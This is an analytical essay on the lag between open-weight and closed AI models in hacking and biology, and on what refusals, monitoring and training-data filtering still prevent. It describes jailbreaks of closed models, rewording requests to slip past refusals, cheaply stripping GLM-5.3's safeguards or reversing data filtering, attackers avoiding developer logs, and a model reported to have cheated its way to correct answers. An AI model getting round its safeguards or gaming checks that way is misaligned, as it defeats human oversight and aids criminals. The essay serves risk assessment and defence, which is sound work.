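| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, network attack | 4.5 |

Public tests probably overstate the abilities of open-weight models. The questions and answers are online, so they can end up in training data, and developers can also train models on similar tasks until their scores rise. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

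CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, they scored 41.7% and 78%. Leaked answers may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, since the two tests involve different work and PortBench gives stronger models more room to score higher.

Private tests can instead understate a model's ability. To keep their questions secret, some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies rather than the developer's own service, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by running the weights on its own servers and first checking that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

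A test that is too easy hides the lag. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but scores this close to the maximum barely indicate how far apart the models are. Comparisons between closed models had the same problem in the spring. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but many early comparisons used benchmarks on which both were already close to the maximum. The difference became clear only when harder tests came out.

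Token limits matter most on long tasks. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, and that its results were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A model that uses many tokens per step will hit the limit sooner and look less able than it is. The limit doesn't seem to matter much on the short tasks. When AISI raised it twentyfold, on a larger set of tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

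Attackers budget in money rather than tokens, and open-weight models are cheaper. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro. The extra attempts would help if V4-Pro usually failed by chance, but much less if it could not do some step at all. On this network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was cheaper than Opus, seven months older than V4-Pro and not at the frontier even when it was released.

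Testers also differ in how much effort they put into elicitation, which means getting the best performance from a model, such as by trying different prompts, tools and settings. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI made no special elicitation effort with the open-weight models and thinks its setup probably underestimates them slightly. Criminals with a particular goal have a strong reason to make that effort, so the true lag may be slightly shorter than AISI's figure.

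A lag based on release dates, however, is a minimum for how far open-weight developers trail the best closed model in existence, because closed developers have models they haven't yet released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and made it generally available in April 2025, so the lag behind o3 is four months longer when measured from the announcement. Anthropic had an earlier version of Mythos Preview before announcing the model, and other closed developers presumably have models that nobody outside has tested.

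The right date to start measuring the lag depends on the purpose. Criminals couldn't buy Mythos Preview, so its announcement in April matters mainly for defenders, who began to get access then and could start preparing.

Short and long tasks can also give very different impressions of the same model. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Opus 5.5 and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro can't take over the Zero Energy network, which GPT-6 Astra can. Kimi K3 showed a similar mismatch in July, and The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general subjects and programming.

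The most reliable estimates of the lag L for judging restraint come from tests of the dangerous ability itself that are new or private and that the best models can't yet ace. For hacking in 2026, those estimates are roughly four to seven months. The three-month figure for general ability is too short, and the eight to ten months on private tests is probably too long, since few of those tests have much to do with hacking.

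### A steady lag with rising danger

A constant lag does not mean a constant level of danger. If C(t) is the ability of the best closed model at time t, and open-weight models trail by L months, then the best open-weight model has ability

O(t) = C(t − L)

If the lag L is constant, open-weight models improve exactly as fast as closed models did L months earlier. A sudden jump in closed models is therefore followed L months later by a jump of the same size in models that anyone can download.

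In July 2026, the best open-weight model that AISI had compared stalled a third of the way through an attack on a badly defended network. Later that month, Kimi K3 could sometimes finish that attack. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's tasks and can sometimes take over a network with up-to-date antivirus, for about $42 per successful run. Throughout this period, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months.

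A shrinking lag doesn't necessarily mean that closed models are losing their advantage. gentic.news' *Claude Mythos Clears All UK Cyberattack Simulators, Doubling Speed Revised* reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long AI hacking ability takes to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. If ability doubles every T months and open-weight models trail by L months, the best closed model is 2^(L/T) times as capable as the best open-weight model at the same time. In the middle of AISI's range for 2025, L was eight months, the same as T, so the factor was 2. In the middle of the July range, L was 5.5 months, and with a T of 4.7 the factor is about 2.25. These inputs are rough, but they show how the lag could fall by almost a third while closed models stayed at least as far ahead in ability.

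In the earlier formula, L has stayed about the same while B, the monthly harm a new model makes possible, has probably grown. A larger B raises both the harm that restraint can prevent and the harm that remains once an open-weight equivalent appears.

Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through security fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and each needed only one click from a victim. GLM-5.3 is also much easier to run than Kimi K3 because it has about a ninth as many parameters (320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

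Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to gain the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. If the lag holds, those abilities would include breaking into a network like Zero Energy. The lag might not hold, because every estimate here rests on a handful of models from a few Chinese companies, and one early or late release could change the estimated lag by months.

It would take longer for people to be able to run such a model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models from up to a year earlier. That estimate was for general performance, and nobody has shown that it applies to hacking. If it does, a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview could run on a gaming computer by about April 2027.

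## What safeguards on closed models still prevent in cyberattacks

When a closed model refuses to help a criminal break into a company, he can give up, look for a way past the safeguards, or switch to an open-weight model. The share of harm that restraint blocks (s in the earlier formula) depends on how many criminals do each of these. Nobody has counted, but there is evidence on how hard the safeguards are to beat and on what a criminal gains and loses by switching.

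### Getting past the safeguards

In the most direct comparison, from Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues tried simple ways of getting past the safeguards on GLM-5.3 and on Claude models in simulated tests. The attempts worked between 64% and 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never worked on Claude.

Anthropic was evaluating its own safeguards against a competitor's, though, and tests with simple techniques only show how well safeguards hold up against attackers who make little effort. Techdirt reported that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, triggered the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. The controls came three days after Fable 5 went on sale, so even a heavily guarded closed model can be jailbroken within days, though its developer can then withdraw it.

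The American testers at CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking, and the earlier GLM-5.2 refused most, but not all, of them. It still refused most when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so a criminal who used one might have got less help than without it.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building browser exploits but didn't mention crime. The model could take up to 300 turns on each task and never refused. It therefore refuses to help a criminal who says what he is doing, but not one who just gives it the task. The Addis Ababa hacker found the same weakness in two closed models when he reworded his requests.

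CAISI ran these tests with the model's refusal training intact, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's study, reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. Only one person has to pay this, since they can share the modified copy with everyone else.

Open-weight models often have no safeguards to remove. The security company Irregular ran the official version of GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

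AISI found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking, but Faisal notes that only Mythos 5 had its safeguards switched off for the test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described the hacking abilities that American models showed in the July tests as nearly impossible to reach through their public versions. A criminal with no special access may therefore already get more hacking help from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lacks refusals, than from Mythos 5.

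### What a criminal loses by switching

A criminal who switches to a weaker model does less harm than he would have with the closed one, so safeguards can be worth having even if almost everyone they stop turns to another model. How much they help depends on the quality of the alternative, as a made-up example illustrates.

Suppose 100 criminals would each do one unit of harm with a closed model that had no safeguards. With safeguards, 20 give up, 10 get past the safeguards and 70 switch to another model. The 10 who get past the safeguards still do 10 units of harm. The 70 who switch do harm in proportion to how often their new model succeeds compared with the closed one.

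The table combines these invented criminals with real scores for building complete browser exploits. Kimi K3's scores come from a joint British and American test published by NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI. They are compared with the average of the best closed models. For GLM-5.3, the table uses the scores Vonk reports from Anthropic's test against Mythos Preview.

| Open-weight alternative | Complete exploits, open-weight against closed | Harm left, out of 100 | s |
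|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July) | 0 of 41, against 20 of 41 | 10 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5.3 (September) | 50 of 410, against 56 of 410 | 72.5 | 0.275 |
| An exact equal | The same | 80 | 0.2 |

In this example, safeguards that would have blocked nine tenths of the harm in July block little more than a quarter of it two months later, even though the safeguards and the criminals are the same. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, the safeguards only prevent harm from people who give up instead of switching to it.

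Browser exploits are an extreme case, and most crime needs less ability. The gap between open-weight and closed models in writing convincing scam emails was probably small long before GLM-5.3, so s would have been close to 0.2 all along for that kind of crime. But GPT-6 Astra can take over a simulated network that both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to take over. A criminal who wants that ability and can't get past OpenAI's safeguards has no open-weight model to switch to yet.

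A refusal is most likely to stop someone with little skill or commitment, and open-weight models are making cyberattacks easier for those people. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards. Criminals had been buying malicious chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen access keys from each other, but a threat analyst told Axios that they could now download GLM-5.2 and build their own versions of those tools.

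However, attackers need skill to make use of a model even when it complies with their requests. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that many of the AI-made exploits and malware that researchers had found in real use weren't very good, and that attackers' skill at using AI on a large scale lagged behind their desire to do so. If skill is the main obstacle, it limits what criminals can do with closed models too, and removing the safeguards would add less harm than the test scores suggest.

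Newer models may need less skill from the user. Vonk describes how a researcher at Anthropic set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. The researcher was a professional who knew what to ask for and could recognise a working exploit, so the experiment shows how much labour GLM-5.3 can save an expert, but not how far a beginner would get.

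### Running costs

Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

On long network attacks, GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much per run as either Opus model, and V4-Pro about a seventieth.

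A saving of $9 or even $80 is irrelevant to a gang trying to extort a large sum from one company. It matters more to someone who attacks small targets in bulk. At AISI's prices, 10,000 tasks would cost $125,000 with Opus 4.5 and $2,800 with V4-Pro, so a criminal could make money from victims who would have been unprofitable to attack before. Safeguards don't prevent this, and a closed developer could only compete on price by making its own model cheaper for criminals as well.

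These are developers' advertised prices for their own services, and criminals may pay something quite different. Those with a stolen access key can use the closed model at someone else's expense. Those who want privacy have to run the open-weight model themselves. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which is a lot of equipment for one person. He expects a black market in which some criminals run the models and sell access to others, as they already sell malicious software and stolen logins.

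Low prices don't seem to have been enough to make criminals switch to open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost less than a fortieth as much per task as Opus 4.5, but a reader who commented on Saxe's post was surprised that criminals had not taken to the V4 models as they had to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He guessed that the large models were too hard to set up and that renting them from a hosting company was risky because the company might be watching. His view of what criminals use is one person's impression.

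### The risk of being watched

Saxe thinks attackers were deterred mainly by the record they left behind. Before GLM-5.2, he argues, an attacker could open fake accounts and talk a closed model into helping, but the developer kept logs. If anyone discovered the attack later, those logs would expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe believes this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents over the previous nine months. An attacker who runs GLM-5.2 on his own hardware leaves no such record with a developer.

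A small risk of exposure can outweigh a large difference in ability between models. Suppose a break-in is worth $100,000 to a criminal and would succeed 30% of the time with a closed model and 20% of the time with an open-weight one. The closed model is worth $10,000 more to him per attempt, on average. If exposure would cost him $200,000 in lost income and equipment, a 5% chance of it cancels that advantage. These figures are invented, but they show how monitoring can deter people whom refusals don't stop.

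Monitoring also gives the developer more chances to catch an attacker. A refusal depends on judging one request, and a request to test a login page may well be innocent. Over several weeks, the same user might test the login pages of 14 unrelated companies and then ask how to sort through their customer records, which is much harder to explain. The developer can then ban the account. A determined attacker can open another, but that takes time and gives the developer another chance to notice him.

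Developers also publish some of what they find. Saxe cites two reports from Anthropic, one about a criminal who used Claude Code for extortion and one about an espionage campaign, disclosed in November 2025. In the espionage campaign, a group that Anthropic believes was working for the Chinese state used Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have discovered the campaign this way.

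The espionage case is also evidence against relying on refusals, because Claude carried out much of the attack before Anthropic intervened. But because the model was closed, Anthropic was able to notice the attack and other organisations could learn from it.

Such reports can't show whether attackers are moving to open-weight models, because Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. If half of its criminal users switched to GLM-5.3, Anthropic would see only a fall in misuse. Investigators who work from the victim's side are better placed to detect such a switch. OALABS Research identified both models used in the Addis Ababa break-ins without having developed either, and it could have identified an open-weight model from similar traces.

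Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company is a middle option between using a closed model and running an open-weight one on a private server. Some hosts promise to keep no record of what their customers do. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the security firm Dragos caught a number of hosts breaking that promise, and that OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, removed 125 services that had made the promise. This is bad for honest customers, but it also means that a criminal who rents an open-weight model can't be sure that nobody is keeping logs. Criminals avoid this risk completely only if they run the model themselves or trust another criminal to run it.

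Saxe's argument implies that closed developers' strict refusals may deprive defenders of information while preventing few attacks, if they drive attackers from a model with logs to one without. He would accept attackers sometimes reaching the best closed models if that were necessary to get those models to defenders. This makes sense for abilities that open-weight models already have, but much less for an ability that criminals can't get elsewhere, because a refusal could prevent the attack, while a log might only help to explain it afterwards.

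### What has happened since GLM-5.3

So far the evidence has been about what attackers could do. Whether they have done it is harder to establish.

GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and went on public sale in the spring without causing a catastrophe. This gave sceptics an early argument that the danger was exaggerated, but OpenAI sold the model with safeguards and monitoring, which could also explain the lack of a catastrophe. Epoch AI also found that GPT-5.5 was weak at building exploits, which is another problem with the argument.

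GLM-5.3 is a better test because its safeguards are so weak. In *The cyber risk discourse is broken* (October 2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He thought attacks would have accelerated rather than jumped suddenly.

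A month without public evidence of severe attacks is less reassuring when attacks take longer to come to light. Someone might start with a 50% estimate that an open-weight model this capable leads to a wave of severe attacks. If such a wave would produce public evidence within a month 60% of the time, and similar evidence would appear 10% of the time without a wave, a month with no such evidence should lower the estimate to 31%. But criminals need time to learn a new tool, and victims may take months to notice a break-in and longer to disclose it. If a wave would produce public evidence within a month only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 47%.

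Waiting longer won't fix a weakness in Lambert's conclusion about April. By the time Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, vetted organisations had spent more than four months using Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws. Criminals with open weights in April would have faced software without those fixes. A quiet September could mean that the danger was always small, or that the delay gave defenders enough time to reduce it.

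Lambert returned to the subject on October 30 in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), which responds to "Black October", a wave of critical flaws that researchers disclosed in widely used software, and to a huge theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it, and that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, a criminal with an exploit like the ones Epoch AI built for Firefox would still have to get victims to visit a web page containing it.

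The events of October don't settle the matter, because a flaw can be disclosed without being used in an attack. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. With a steady share, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled. That would fit Lambert's idea of an acceleration, but the figures don't show which models the attackers used, if they used any.

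The largest case is the theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism's account of the company's investigation says the attackers spent months preparing, which included sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was one of Binance's own and that the other steps needed no AI. North Korea was stealing cryptocurrency long before GLM-5.3 existed, so this theft is poor evidence that open-weight models have changed much.

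In late November Nanos and colleagues listed many other recent incidents, including breaches at the password manager 1Password and at the AI hosting company Fireworks. They don't name an AI model behind any of the breaches, and their list also includes failures that weren't attacks, such as a halt to US air traffic after a router upgrade.

None of these accounts traces a serious attack to an open-weight model. That counts somewhat against Saxe's June prediction that attackers would probably learn to automate their work with AI agents before the end of the year. If logs had been the main deterrent, the release of GLM-5.2 should have freed attackers to act. Baker's explanation, that most attackers lack the skill, better fits the lack of such reports.

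But Saxe's argument also implies that the evidence will be hard to find. Attackers who run their own models leave the developer nothing to report, so their attacks would show up as a rise in break-ins whose tools nobody can identify. Counting attacks and losses would be a better test than searching for cases that name GLM. The number of exploited flaws has doubled, which hints that attackers are running their own models, but they could also have exploited the flaws with closed models, or by hand once the flaws were public.

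Lambert and Saxe disagree about how much harm to expect. If Lambert is right, B is smaller than Anthropic feared in April, so there was less harm for safeguards to prevent. If Saxe is right, closed models' logs prevented a good deal of harm until June and have prevented less since. Either way, once anyone can download a model that hacks as well as a closed one, the closed model's developer has more reason to keep monitoring than to keep strict refusals, because monitoring hinders honest users less and still catches the criminals who haven't switched to open models.

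## Biological weapons: whether the answer differs

Most of the evidence so far comes from hacking, where attacks happen every day and defenders can usually repair the damage. A biological attack would be far rarer, but it could kill millions of people. The attacker would also need laboratory skill and materials, which they could not get by downloading a model.

### How the calculation changes

The delay before open-weight models catch up gives defenders less chance to prepare for biological attacks than for hacking. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks of hearing about it, but the first covid-19 vaccines, developed at record speed, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in biology, as they do in hacking, an equivalent open-weight model would arrive before a vaccine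 developed at that speed. Defenders also wouldn't know which vaccine to make, because a test of a model's abilities doesn't reveal which disease an attacker will choose.

Some defences are quicker to put in place. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order, to catch customers asking for parts of a dangerous virus. Stricter screening could plausibly be in place within months.

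In the earlier formula, weaker preparation means a smaller d. If d falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the other numbers stay the same, restraint avoids about 50 units of harm in the six-month case instead of 66. Nearly all of the 50 units come from blocking misuse during the lag. Each extra month of lag is worth 7.9 units instead of 7, because preparation would have removed less of that month's harm.

B matters much more, and it is very hard to estimate. Suppose a model raised the monthly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in 100,000. B would average 10 deaths a month, and restraint would save about 50 lives. If the model raised the chance by one in 1,000, restraint would save about 5,000. Both probabilities are invented, and there are too few past attacks to choose between them.

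Researchers would also learn little by waiting to see whether attacks happen. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has raised the yearly chance of an attack from 0.1% to 1%. A year without an attack should lower their estimate only from 50% to 49.8%. Researchers therefore measure uplift directly, by giving people a model and seeing what they can do with it.

### What novices can do with a model's help

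*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped lab. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The participants worked without instructors on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus, using harmless materials.

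The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. People with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8%, against 55.3%) and got further through most procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

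So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its designers had expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of those with them to complete the core tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. Outside forecasters also expected more people to finish than did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records. Their forecasts were 12% without models and 27% with them.

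The models may have helped so little partly because they often gave wrong answers on the hardest design task, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The same generation of models helps novices far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them,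 so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

This study was less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. A few participants found some of the questions online, and the researchers couldn't rule out that people in the internet-only group had secretly used a model, which would make the measured uplift too small. But the difference between 1.4 and 4.16 is probably mostly due to the tasks, since answering a question about a laboratory technique is much easier than performing it.

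Smaller studies fit this pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic laboratory test with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and a trial in which Claude Opus 4 gave a 2.53-fold uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials of how much AI helps people acquire biological weapons contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

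This evidence offers little reassurance about today's models. Trials take months to plan and run, and the newest model in the Massachusetts trial is now well over a year old. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial about every six months, and recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. It also recommends studying how much models help experts. Trained biologists already have the manual skills that the novices lacked, and might gain more from a model that fills gaps in their knowledge.

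### The gpt-oss study and later releases

OpenAI faced this uncertainty in August 2025, when it had to decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Developers had usually tested how often an open-weight model refused harmful requests, but anyone can train refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

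They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on biology problems while it had access to a web browser. They also tried to improve its hacking, with little success.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than a version of o3 without refusals on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests and found the two models roughly equal. The retrained model was generally a little better than the open-weight models already available from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk, and the small size of that possible increase was part of its reason for going ahead.

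The comparison probably overstated the risk of gpt-oss relative to other open-weight models, since OpenAI didn't retrain those models for harmful tasks. It therefore supports the claim that gpt-oss added little risk, but it doesn't show that restricting closed models had become pointless. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its threshold for high biological risk, but it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as above that threshold. The safeguards on ChatGPT Agent were limiting access to abilities that gpt-oss may not have had.

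Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Many stronger ones have followed, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares it with 12 other open-weight models and rates its biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds nothing material to what they already offer. OpenAI had used similar reasoning 15 months earlier, but compared its model with much weaker ones. Wallace and colleagues had warned that risk could build up in this way.

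Reflection also ran a human trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for recreating a historical pandemic virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

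Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't really establish that, because it had no group without a model and only ten people per model. The high score is also hard to dismiss as an outlier, because if the worry is a rare attack with enormous consequences, the best result among many would-be attackers matters more than the average. One success in ten could be due to luck or an unusually able participant, and it would take a much larger trial to find out.

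### How open-weight models do on biology tests

Reflection's report has the broadest recent comparison of open-weight models in biology. The table gives scores on four of SecureBio's tests, all of which use written questions. The expert scores are only a rough guide because, on some tests, experts answered only questions in their own fields.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
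|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert figure on the last test. Anyone can therefore download a model that answers such questions better than most specialists, although the Massachusetts trial shows that this is far from enough to get a beginner through the laboratory work.

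The models did less well at disguising dangerous DNA sequences so that the software used to screen DNA orders would miss them. Kimi K3 did best, averaging 46.2%, and Beam scored 27.9%. Nobody ordered any DNA and other AI models did the scoring, so these results don't show that real orders would get through. But they do suggest that companies can't rely on today's screening methods for long.

Most of these models refuse fewer than half of high-risk biology requests. The *BioTIER* (2026) benchmark includes 398 such requests that a model should refuse. In Reflection's tests, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of them, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%. None of the other ten models refused more than 35.9%.

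CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones, and in more detail. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were right. GLM-5.2 did worse on a different set of sensitive biology tasks from the nonprofit SaferAI, refusing none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

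Refusals may burden honest users less in biology than in hacking, where an authorised test and a crime can look identical. Muse Glimmer refused more than three quarters of BioTIER's high-risk requests and still answered at least 97% of the harmless ones. However, 149 of the high-risk requests concern legitimate medical research that someone could misuse, so a model that scores well on BioTIER will refuse some real scientists. A closed developer could serve them through trusted access.

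Open-weight models' lag behind closed models is much less well measured in biology than in hacking. CAISI estimated how far GLM-5.2 trailed closed models overall and in hacking, but gave no separate figure for biology. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. The gpt-oss study allows another rough estimate. Its retrained version of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI never released that version, but it released the ordinary gpt-oss, which others could retrain, around four months after making o3 generally available.

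Open-weight models therefore plausibly lag closed ones by a few months on written biology problems. Neither comparison measures how well a model can guide someone through laboratory work, the ability that would matter most. If closed models gain that ability first, safeguards on them could prevent a great deal of harm, even though open-weight models already beat experts on written tests.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

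Leaving hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data removed only about a sixth of its improvement in exploiting software flaws. Filtering might work better in biology, because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, while writing code or essays requires no knowledge of viruses.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), the best-known test of the idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents about sensitive biology removed. The filtered models did far worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, whereas most earlier safeguards had failed after a few hundred steps.

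Filtering training data more finely may work better still. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model was as bad at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

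These results are less secure than they sound because retraining a small model is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. They also tested models trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how those proteins behave, but retraining restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model.

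Retraining costs more for larger models. Maiwald and colleagues put a single retraining run on a *Deep Ignorance* model at about $50. If the cost grew in proportion to size, the same attack on a model as large as GLM-5.3 would cost roughly $2,300, about twice what it costs to remove GLM-5.3's refusals. This is a crude extrapolation, but it suggests that money alone wouldn't stop a serious attacker. The need to find the right text and know how to retrain a large model might stop a novice, at least until somebody shares a retrained copy.

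Researchers are trying to make retraining harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering the data. Restoring that knowledge in a one-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much retraining text as it did with filtering alone. Raising a $100 retraining cost 20-fold would bring it to only $2,000, so the method would have to work much better on large models to change who can afford an attack.

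An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such material, helped against this, but an attack that combined retraining with supplied information beat every defence they tested. With a filtered model, the attacker still has to find the right documents, which an expert adviser could help with, but much of biology is in published papers.

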